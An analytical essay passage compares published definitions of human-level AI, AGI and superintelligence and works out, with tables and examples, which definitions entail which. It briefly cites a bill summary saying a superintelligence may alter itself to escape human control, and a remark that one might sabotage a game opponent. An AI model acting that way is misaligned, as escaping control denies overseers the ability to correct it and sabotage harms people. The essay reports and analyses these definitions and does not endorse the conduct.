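Bostrom almost certainly meant the best humans. His earlier definitions named "the best human brains", and he called the 2014 version very similar to Good's. Müller and Bostrom also quote the 2014 definition in their survey paper, and they asked respondents about superiority to "every human". But a forecaster who knows only the 2014 definition doesn't have this evidence.

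Definitions of human-level AI can also leave readers to choose which humans to compare against. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI primarily as systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level".

### Margins and ceilings

A superintelligence can score far above the human yardstick only if the test's scale goes high enough. Todd quotes a definition by AI Futures, a forecasting group, under which a superintelligence must lead the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they lead the median professional. In the example, the best expert scores 95, which is 25 points more than the professional, so a superintelligence would have to score 95 + 2 × 25 = 145. That is more than enough to match the best expert, but if the test stops at 100, no machine can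 score 145, however capable it is.

Sometimes a harder test would remove the ceiling. Counting errors instead of correct answers can also reveal a larger gap. A system that scores 99 out of 100 is only four points ahead of an expert who scores 95, but it makes one mistake for every five of the expert's. Whether that is a great margin depends on the work, and in air traffic control it probably is.

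In tic-tac-toe, where careful players can always draw, the ceiling belongs to the task itself, so HLMI's requirement to be better at "every task" is impossible to meet literally. Yudkowsky's allowance for optimal play is part of a graded vocabulary for performance within a domain, which offers a way to repair the definition:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, with some strengths and some weaknesses |
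| Weakly superhuman | Ahead of all humans most of the time, and of most humans all of the time |
| Strongly superhuman | Ahead of all humans by a significant margin |
| Optimal | Impossible to improve on |

The "weakly superhuman" grade is useful where performance varies. For example, a chess program that usually beats the world champion but occasionally loses is weakly superhuman. Without this grade, it is hard to decide whether the program is "better" than the champion.

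The HLMI definition could require machines to be at least weakly superhuman or optimal at every task. Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, would then meet the performance standard for cognitive tasks, provided that its lead in each domain extends to every task in it. The HLMI definition needs to include "or optimal" because the superintelligence would otherwise fail at tic-tac-toe, where it can't beat careful players even most of the time.

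"Par-human" needs a similar adjustment. Taken literally, it describes a machine about as good as most people, which excludes a strongly superhuman machine. A definition of human-level AI based on this grade should therefore say "par-human or better".

The ceiling on performance also depends on what counts as part of the task. Yudkowsky remarks that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent, though it would still be no better at tic-tac-toe itself.

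### Yampolskiy's argument that people are not general

Many definitions of AGI treat people as the model of general intelligence. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) rejects this and argues that human-level AI and AGI are different. He starts by defining an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn.

Yampolskiy then gives examples of things that people cannot learn. Narrow programs can already estimate a speaker's face from a recording of their voice, or work out passwords from the sound of typing. Another example comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a scrambled order. He is sure the person would never learn to see as well as other people. If machines can learn tasks that no human can, people are not general, and an AGI will be able to do things that no person can.

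Yampolskiy next equates AGI with superintelligence, arguing that an AGI could achieve all three forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's book: one that resembles a faster human, one that resembles a group of humans, and one that can do what humans can't. Yampolskiy sums up the result as "HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI", where HLAI is human-level AI and SAI is superintelligence. On this view, the debate about how quickly AI will move from AGI to superintelligence ends in a "hard takeoff, from definitions", because an AGI would already be superintelligent.

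The first half of the argument works if one accepts the definition of generality, but many people use a different one. Yampolskiy quotes a definition from Wikipedia, under which an AGI can understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. AGI then only has to match people at what people can do, so the example of scrambled optic nerves is irrelevant.

The second half is weaker because generality concerns the range of tasks a machine can learn, while superintelligence also requires it to outperform humans by a margin. A machine might be able to learn every task, but only to the standard of a mediocre professional. Yampolskiy could reply that playing chess well and playing it brilliantly are different things to learn, and that an AGI must be able to learn both.

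That reply addresses the machine's potential but not its present abilities. A machine that can learn surgery may not have learned it yet. How long the learning takes depends on the machine and its circumstances, so we can't infer the speed of takeoff from a definition.

Even if Yampolskiy is right that AGI would be a superintelligence, superintelligence does not come before human-level AI. His AGI can learn everything that a human can, so human-level AI arrives earlier or at the same time. His view rules out only a period with AGI but no superintelligence.

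Yampolskiy also suggests that, in one sense, AI was smarter than any human by 2020. Machines could already translate between hundreds of languages and win most games. He argues that a single agent with all their abilities would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

This claim depends on taking an average. Suppose there are 10,000 possible tasks and a versatile person can do 1,000 of them. A machine that can do none of those 1,000 but can do 2,000 others has twice the person's average score. It wouldn't be human-level AI on any definition discussed here.

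### Minimal AGI, full AGI and whether the lower bar has been met

Legg now gives the typical and the best yardsticks separate names. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond both. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later.

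During those years, a machine could appear that is far better than typical people at almost everything but cannot produce a new theory. Anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with typical humans could then correctly say that superintelligence had arrived before full AGI.

Several writers think machines have already reached the typical person's level. In March 2025 Aguirre listed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as "human-competitive", meaning they perform tasks at an average human level and sometimes above it. In their *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the claim that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

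Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that humans have general intelligence, so Yampolskiy's objection doesn't arise for them. They set aside the view that nobody has it as "too disconnected from most AI discourse" (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026). *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Readers may well take the second term to mean something more demanding.

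The argument resumed in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said after the release of GPT-6 Astra that the AGI era had begun. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, kept to his forecast for 2028, and doubted that GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's own definition.

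OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which humans. Morris and colleagues matched this definition to their "Exceptional" level, two levels above "Competent". Brockman and Legg could therefore agree about everything GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes earlier claims that AGI had arrived to conflicting definitions.

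Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Marcus thinks Legg lowered it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that people raise it whenever a machine meets it, until being human seems to involve PhD-level mathematics and prizewinning fiction.

Todd thought it too soon to call the models of early 2026 AGI. He judged them worse than almost all humans at some things, such as managing anything that took more than a couple of days. Later models have improved but still fail at some ordinary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time,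 across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

Those figures bear on Legg's test for minimal AGI. A system passes if it can do all the typical human tasks and teams with full access to it can't find a weak point after months of searching. Kelly and colleagues found weak points in all 18 models. They chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the figures don't show what share of everyday tasks the models can do.

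Whether machines have reached the typical person's level therefore depends on how many cognitive tasks the standard covers. There is a strong case that they have if the standard is most cognitive tasks, but they probably haven't if it is virtually all the cognitive tasks that ordinary people can do. By the first standard, human-level AI came before superintelligence, assuming no superintelligence exists yet. If the standard is instead the best expert at each task, which milestone will come first is still unknown.

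## Definitions that build the order in

Under some definitions, superintelligence entails human-level AI, so it can't come first. Some of these definitions put both milestones on a single scale of intelligence, with superintelligence higher up. Others define superintelligence as a kind of AGI, so a machine that isn't an AGI can't qualify, however capable it is. But a single scale orders only overall scores, and the second method works only as well as the definition of AGI it uses.

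### Chalmers's three levels

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, names three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers assumes, as a simplification, that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. If the most intelligent human has the value *m* and a mouse has the value *u*, AI++ begins at

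*m* + (*m* − *u*).

The threshold for AI++ is higher than *m*, because people are more intelligent than mice. Since *m* is higher than the human average, every AI++ is also an AI+ and an AI.

Changing the scale can change which systems count as superintelligent, but it doesn't change this order. If a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 100, AI++ begins at 199. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the mouse scores 0 and the human 2, so AI++ begins at 4, which is 10,000 on the original scale. A system that scores 500 on the original scale is a superintelligence only on that scale, but it is an AI on both. Chalmers discusses rescaling because it threatens his argument that AI+ will lead to AI++, and he limits that argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

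He also doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so the fast but otherwise ordinary intellect that Bostrom called weak superintelligence would not be AI+. He counts people with brain implants as artificial, which narrows the gap between enhanced humans and machines, and he keeps the human baseline at today's level even if people later improve.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Chalmers doesn't say how to calculate an intelligence value. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". An environment here is any task or situation that a computer could in principle simulate. It sends the agent observations and rewards, the agent responds with actions, and the total reward can't exceed 1. The score of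 an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones on the principle of Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

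Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and chess carries little weight. Legg and Hutter argue that even a basic program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can compute exact scores either, because no program can compute K for every environment.

Where humans fall on this scale is uncertain. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people might score little better than some machine learning algorithms. If so, a machine could exceed the human score without being able to do most human jobs.

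### How an average hides a weak task

If the threshold for superintelligence on this scale is higher than the threshold for human-level AI, a superintelligent system always has a higher overall score than a system that reaches only the threshold for human-level AI. It may still score lower on some individual tasks. In the invented example below, the simplest of three tasks has four times the weight of the most complex.

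| | Simple task (weight 4) | Medium task (weight 2) | Complex task (weight 1) | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine | 100 | 90 | 10 | 67 | 84 |

The machine has the higher average, but it does very badly on the complex task. If superintelligence means a weighted average of at least 80, it entails human-level AI defined as a weighted average of at least 60, but not human-level AI defined as a score of at least 60 on every task. The weighting increases the machine's lead from 7 points to 24 because it discounts the task the machine can't do.

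A high enough threshold would guarantee a minimum score on every task. A machine with perfect scores on the first two tasks and 60 on the third has a weighted average of 94.3, so any machine that averages more than this must score above 60 on all three. With the real formula, the threshold would have to be far closer to the maximum, because complex environments carry little weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. Legg and Hutter infer only that an agent with a very high score does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in "many" complex ones.

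*Intelligence via ultrafilters* also objects that the score depends on a reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes the lengths by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable languages. But if an environment's description becomes just ten bits shorter, that environment counts 1,024 times as much, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. The thresholds for both milestones therefore have to use the same language.

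Other definitions compare results game by game or group by group. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game and is not outperformed in any. Experts must also judge its strategy to be no worse than average in every game. Under this definition, a superhuman AGI is at least human-level in every game, but the required margin is tiny, since a machine that wins one game and ties the rest could qualify.

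*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks. It divides the machine's average lead in each family by the standard error, a measure of how uncertain that average is, and suggests that the result should be at least 2. The machine therefore can't make up for weakness in one family with strength in another, but it can still do badly on some tasks within a family. The test also measures confidence in the lead more than its size. For example, an average lead of one point over 100 tasks is enough if the leads have a standard deviation of four points, because the standard error is then 0.4 and the result is 2.5.

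### Superintelligence as a kind of AGI

Genewein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, take inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score but define their milestones in words. They define an AGI as a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as "an artificial general intelligence" that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The quoted phrase makes every ASI an AGI by definition.

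The rest of the definition would almost guarantee this anyway. A large group of experts should outperform the median person, and "virtually all" is more than "most". Only the AGI definition is limited to cognitive tasks, so if those were a very small share of human activity, an ASI's few exceptions could include most of them, but that is far-fetched.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The group can rely on one person whenever that works best, so it can't do worse than its best member. The restriction to 2010 technology stops the experts from building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

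Genewein and colleagues also describe an AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human". Like "par-human", this phrase has to be read as a minimum.

Genewein and colleagues remark that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. It would be an AGI as long as the set included most cognitive tasks. A machine that performed like a good expert but not a top one could therefore be a lower form of superintelligence by their account and still fall short of Aguirre's "full" AGI, which has to match top experts.

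### Do the "Levels of AGI" contain one another?

Morris and colleagues propose levels that appear to be ordered from lowest to highest, with ASI at the top. A system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks.

| Level | Performance | Does it entail the level below? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Not applicable |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Yes, if level 1 is a minimum |
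| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Yes |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Yes |
| 5. Superhuman (ASI) | Better than 100% of humans | Yes, with the same coverage |

The percentiles are in the right order, but the required shares of tasks may not be. Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect "a very high percentage", probably not 100%. Elsewhere they say that an ASI can do "a wide range of tasks" at a level no human can match, and a wide range might be less than most. As with "virtually all", an ASI is certain to be Competent only if the ASI level requires at least as large a share of tasks as the Competent level.

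The list of tasks must stay the same too. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might have abilities that humans lack, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. If someone added 150 tasks of this kind to a test of 100 human tasks, a machine that did all the new tasks and 20 of the old ones would pass 170 out of 250, or 68%. It would outperform everyone on most of the longer list but do only a fifth of the human tasks.

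"Levels of AGI" says that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But it also says that a system that passes most of the benchmark can be treated as having reached the level "for practical purposes". A forecaster who applies the first, stricter rule to Competent AGI and the second to ASI could predict that ASI will come first, even though it is the higher level.

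### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The forecasting group whose definition of superintelligence Todd quotes uses a longer sequence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has five main milestones after the present:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research and development |
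| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the project's top researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first three definitions are properly nested. A footnote requires every SAR to be an AC as well. A SIAR must also be an AC, keep to the SAR's computing budget and have better research judgement. The group measures a SIAR's lead in standard deviations, which have no maximum, unlike scores on a test marked out of 100. It places the top researcher and the AI in an imaginary, infinitely large population of researchers. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR must be nine above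 it.

TED-AI is defined separately from AC. The precise version requires an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. AI research and the coding that an AI project needs could both fall in the other 5% if each counts as a small enough group of jobs. ASI uses the same 95%, so by definition a machine could be an ASI without being an AC. That would be a strange outcome, because AI research produces superintelligence in the model, but AC coming before ASI is a forecast rather than part of the definitions.

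An earlier definition, in the group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, was stricter. According to the news site DIGIT, it described ASI as vastly better than the best human at "every cognitive task", which would include coding and AI research. Changing "every" to "virtually all" made the definition easier to satisfy but removed the guarantee that ASI would surpass humans at those two tasks.

Being an ASI nearly entails being a TED-AI, since both definitions use the same share of jobs and ASI requires better performance. But only the TED-AI definition sets an explicit limit on computing power. A TED-AI needn't do all the jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. If "fully automate" in the ASI definition means doing all the work at once with one company's resources, ASI is stricter here too, and every ASI is a TED-AI. If an ASI may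 do the jobs one at a time, a machine that performs well enough but needs too much computing power could be an ASI without being a TED-AI.

The AC milestone has the same weakness as an average. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes an AC as an AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. This compares the AI's total value with that of the engineers, so an AI could meet this definition and still be unable to do some of their work.

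### Is intelligence one quantity?

Many people reject a single scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter themselves describe how widely psychologists disagree. Charles Spearman proposed one general ability, while J. P. Guilford divided intelligence into 120 categories and later 150. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise measures of "universal intelligence" for treating the choice of abilities as purely technical, when it also involves judgements about which abilities are desirable.

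Spearman's main evidence was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers accepts that these correlations may not hold in machines, and he reformulates his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only an ability, such as programming, that can be used to build systems with more of that ability, and some other ability that improves along with it. The reformulated argument may still support the prediction of an intelligence explosion, but it orders the milestones only one ability at a time. A machine far beyond the best human programmer is at least an average programmer, but it might be bad at everything else.

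Genewein and colleagues instead place their milestones so far apart on the scale that they see no need to say exactly where each begins. They also accept that real systems may have uneven abilities even if the scale is smooth.

The three-task example shows how much this answer achieves. If the two simpler tasks have equal weight, the machine, with scores of 100, 90 and 10, beats the person, who scores 60 on each task, unless the complex task gets more than about 41% of the total weight. If scores have no upper limit and the machine's first two rise to 1,000 and 900, the complex task needs almost 95%. A larger gap therefore keeps the machine ahead under many more weightings, and people who disagree about what matters can still agree on the overall ranking, but the machine still scores only 10 on the complex task. A coarse scale is good enough for discussing progress from AGI to ASI, as Genewein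 and colleagues want to do, but it can't show that a superintelligence will match humans at each task.

### The price of stipulation

Making AGI part of the definition of superintelligence avoids the problem of averages, but it can leave a very powerful machine unclassified. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a "key prerequisite" for generality, though they haven't settled whether a system must pass particular tasks that test this ability. If it must, a machine that far outperforms every expert at nearly everything but can't learn a new skill after its training is not an AGI, so it can't be an ASI. It wouldn't fit the only other column in their table either, because that column is for narrow AI, such as chess programs and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and this machine could do almost every job.

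Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a similar problem with AGI, where a system could threaten national security but not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. If superintelligence has to be AGI in this demanding sense, the system can't be called superintelligent either. Their definition of superintelligence avoids the problem by not mentioning AGI, but it doesn't guarantee that AGI comes first.

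The choice of definition also affects dates. If the machine that can't learn appears in 2035 and its successor gains the missing ability in 2038, AGI and superintelligence both arrive in 2038 under the stipulated definition. Superintelligence arrives in 2035, three years before AGI, if the definition requires only great superiority at virtually all tasks. Anyone worried about what the first machine could do would want to know about it in 2035. For policy, instead of waiting for AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend watching for specific dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

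## Which published definitions entail which

Forecasters often take the two milestones from sources that were not written to fit together, for example by comparing Bostrom's superintelligence with a survey's definition of human-level AI. For many such pairs, comparing coverage, yardstick and margin is enough to show whether one definition entails the other. But some definitions of human-level AI also set conditions on price, sales or independence, and a very capable machine can fail to meet these.

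### Cost and commercial availability

Under Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI, machines must do every task "more cheaply" than human workers. Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence have no price requirement. Suppose a superintelligence costs $1,000 an hour to run and works ten times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human work costs $100. It is cheaper than a lawyer who charges $300 an hour but five times as expensive as a call-centre worker who costs $20. Because HLMI covers every task, the machine must be cheaper than even the cheapest human labour. At $1,000 an hour, it would have to work more than 50 times as fast as the call-centre worker.

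A superintelligence would presumably be good at cutting costs, including its own. If it could quickly design a cheap version of itself, HLMI would follow almost at once, because Grace and colleagues asked about what is feasible. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee that a cheap version is possible. Hardware might be too expensive for years, however much the machine knows about design.

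LEAP's definition of AGI includes conditions on price and commercial availability, so a superintelligence that a company or government kept for its own use would not qualify. A system could also become AGI with no change in its capabilities, if its owner put it on sale or reduced its price.

### Working unaided

HLMI also requires "unaided" machines, and OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" ones. Suppose a system outperforms every expert at long projects when a person divides each project into steps and checks the results, but stalls without that help. Whether it is a superintelligence depends on whether work done with help counts under the definition. Bostrom's word "intellect" suggests that the machine must do the thinking itself. If so, the system is neither a superintelligence nor human-level AI, and it is not a counterexample to the claim that the first implies the second. A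 definition that only requires AI to "outperform" humans is less clear on this point.

"Unaided" can't sensibly exclude tools, because surgeons and accountants use them too. It most plausibly means "without human help".

Some definitions of superintelligence have their own autonomy condition. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 US Senate bill, an artificial superintelligence works for long stretches without human direction, is at least as good as people in most cognitive domains, and may be able to alter itself to escape human control. Adding such a condition to a definition of superintelligence can't stop it from implying human-level AI, because the condition only reduces the number of machines that count as superintelligent.

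### One system or many

"One key opens every door" and "every door has a key that opens it" are different claims. The first implies the second, because the same key will do for each door, but a building where every door has its own key satisfies only the second. Definitions of AI milestones can differ in the same way. If D(s, t) means that system *s* does task *t* well enough, the two claims are:

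- One system does every task: ∃s ∀t D(s, t).
- Every task is done by some system: ∀t ∃s D(s, t).

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the invented example below, each of the three tasks has a system that does it, but neither of the two systems does all three.

| | Contract law | Protein design | Piano teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | No |
| System B | No | No | Yes |

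A definition of superintelligence that requires a single system can still entail a definition of human-level AI that allows a collection of systems. Most published pairs fit this pattern. Bostrom defines superintelligence as "an intellect", while HLMI arrives when "machines" can do the work. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues made the plural explicit in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by asking AI researchers when machines would "collectively" be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks.

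Superintelligence need not imply human-level AI if a superintelligence can be a collection of programs but a human-level AI must be a single machine. Thousands of specialised programs, each far better than any expert at its own task, might then count as a superintelligence even though none could replace a person at more than one task.

If connecting all the programs to one menu counts as making a single system, the difference largely disappears. But the bundle would still fail at work that combines skills, such as arguing a lawsuit over a protein patent, unless the list of tasks included that work and one of the programs could already do it.

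A question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses a definition that falls between the two. Its "superintelligent artificial intelligence" must be at least as good as the best human specialists at every task that people could do in 2021. One AI must be responsible for all the tasks, but it may design sub-agents to do them instead of doing them itself. For example, it could build some robots that beat professional footballers and others that are top brain surgeons, even if neither kind could do the other's job.

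The AI also qualifies if it can learn or invent the ability to do "any given task" in less than seven days, with internet access and computing resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. The order of the quantifiers matters here too, because the seven-day limit applies to each task separately. An AI that needed nearly seven days for each of 1,000 tasks, learned one at a time, would take about 19 years to learn them all.

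### Almost all tasks, and the median human

Zhang and Dafoe's *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a survey of 2,000 Americans, also uses the term HLMI but sets a lower standard than Grace and colleagues. Machines must perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The definition has no cost condition, and it excludes tasks that law or culture restricts to people, such as serving on a jury.

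Like Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", the median human may have no training in the task. The 2019 survey avoided this problem by comparing machines with "the median human paid to do that task", and it defined "almost all" as more than 90%.

The strongest of the three survey definitions entails the second, which entails the weakest. If machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as Grace and colleagues' definition requires, they also meet the 2019 definition, which is doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines that meet the 2019 definition also meet Zhang and Dafoe's if just over 90% counts as "almost all", because people paid to do a task are normally at least as good at it as the median person. HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it therefore can't arrive before either of the other two.

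The survey forecasts don't clearly reflect this order. In 2019, newly contacted researchers gave a combined date of 2060 for a 50% chance of the easier milestone. That is two years later than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculate, by the same method, for a similar group who answered under the stricter wording in 2016. But 49 of the 2016 researchers answered again in 2019, still under the stricter wording, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, 16 years after the new group's date for the easier milestone. Because the groups contained different people and the group of 49 was small, the dates are weak evidence of how much attention respondents paid to the definitions.

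Zhang and Dafoe found that the American public expected HLMI much sooner than experts did. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028. The researchers doubted that the easier definition explained the gap, partly because a 2017 pilot survey had produced similar results. They say the pilot used Grace and colleagues' definition, but the wording they print refers to computers that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". This definition is also easier to satisfy than "every task better and more cheaply", so the pilot couldn't show whether the stricter wording would have changed the public's answers.

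### Campaign definitions

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A draft bill by Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), which proposes a moratorium on new AI data centres, quotes the call in its findings but leaves out that description, so readers of the bill must supply their own definition.

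Other campaigners omit the word "essentially". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An essay by the campaigner Miotti, in *The AI Ban We Need*, defines it as AI that "outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks".

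Miotti's definition has no word such as "far" or "substantially", so a narrow lead would be enough. The entailment still holds, because a machine slightly better than the best person at every cognitive task is also better than typical workers and strong professionals at those tasks, and none of the survey definitions of human-level AI discussed here requires a wide margin.

### The verdicts

The table below tests seven definitions of superintelligence against five of human-level AI. Two of the seven have not come up yet. One is from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and also systems able to disempower humanity. The other is "medical superintelligence", which Microsoft has used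 for AI far ahead of doctors.

The verdicts in the table apply only to machines. Where a definition of superintelligence refers to "humans" without saying which, "humans" means the best humans here. Where people already perform perfectly, a machine only has to match them. Anything that Metaculus's AI can learn in its seven days counts as something it can do. "Fails" means that the definitions allow superintelligence without human-level AI, however unlikely that may be.

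| Superintelligence | Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Sandberg and Bostrom's human-level machine | Zhang and Dafoe's HLMI | Grace and colleagues' HLMI | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Holds if "most" is counted alike | Fails: "most" | Fails: "most" | Fails: "most", cost | Fails: "most", price, availability |
| Bostrom 2014 | Holds if most professions are mental work | Holds if a lead in a domain extends to its tasks | Fails: physical tasks | Fails: "virtually all", physical tasks, cost | Fails: "virtually all", price, availability |
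| Good; Miotti | Holds if most professions are mental work | Holds | Fails: physical tasks | Fails: physical tasks, cost | Fails: price, availability |
| Superintelligence Statement | Holds if most professions are mental work | Holds if "essentially all" is at least "virtually all" | Fails: physical tasks | Fails: "essentially all", physical tasks, cost | Fails: "essentially all", price, availability |
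| Metaculus | Holds if sub-agents count as part of the machine | Holds if sub-agents count as part of the machine | Holds | Fails: margin, cost | Fails: price, availability |
| Sanders and Casar | Fails: "broad range" | Fails: "broad range" | Fails: "broad range" | Fails: "broad range", cost | Fails: "broad range", price, availability |
| Medical superintelligence | Fails: one field | Fails: one field | Fails: one field | Fails: one field, cost | Fails: one field, price, availability |

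In only three of the 35 pairs does the superintelligence definition entail the human-level AI definition without a further choice of interpretation. Good's and Miotti's definitions each entail Sandberg and Bostrom's, and Metaculus's entails Zhang and Dafoe's. In eight more pairs, the entailment holds if the reader accepts the interpretation given.

No definition of superintelligence in the table entails Grace and colleagues' HLMI or LEAP's AGI. If LEAP's definition had no price and availability conditions, Good's, Miotti's and Metaculus's definitions would entail it. The Statement's definition still would not, because the few tasks outside "essentially all" could be concentrated in one occupation, and LEAP's definition requires 90% of the tasks in each occupation.

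Even without its cost condition, Grace and colleagues' definition would not follow from Good's, Miotti's or the Statement's. These three cover only mental work, so a machine could satisfy any of them and still be unable to wire a house. Zhang and Dafoe's definition would follow from all three if it were limited to cognitive tasks, as long as "essentially all" is at least as demanding as "almost all".

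### Müller and Bostrom's own pair

Müller and Bostrom's superintelligence entails their HLMI if "most" has the same meaning in both definitions and both describe a single machine. Their HLMI is a single machine, but "machine intelligence", the phrase in their definition of superintelligence, could mean what all machines can do together. In that case the entailment can fail. Suppose there are 100 professions and two programs, each of which far surpasses every human in a different 30 and can't do the rest. Together they far surpass every human in 60 professions, but neither program is an HLMI. Respondents who had just read about HLMI as one machine probably thought of superintelligence the same way, so this reading is unlikely to have affected many answers.

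### Bostrom's superintelligence and Grace's HLMI

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence does not entail Grace and colleagues' HLMI, because it allows exceptions, covers only cognitive performance, and has no cost condition. Any one of these differences is enough to prevent the entailment.

To entail HLMI, a definition would have to require machines that do every kind of paid work, including physical work, better than the people who do it now and for less money. Such a definition would be about economics as well as intelligence. Good and Bostrom wanted to describe a mind that could design better machines or outthink its makers, and such a mind need not clean offices more cheaply than people do. Omitting that requirement doesn't make their definitions defective. But someone who uses Bostrom's definition to date superintelligence and Grace and colleagues' to date human-level AI can't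 treat one date as a limit on the other.

### From domains to tasks

Bostrom's 2014 definition comes closer to entailing Sandberg and Bostrom's, but it refers to domains, while theirs refers to tasks. If being far ahead in a domain only requires being far ahead in it overall, the entailment fails for the same reason as in the earlier example with 50 domains.

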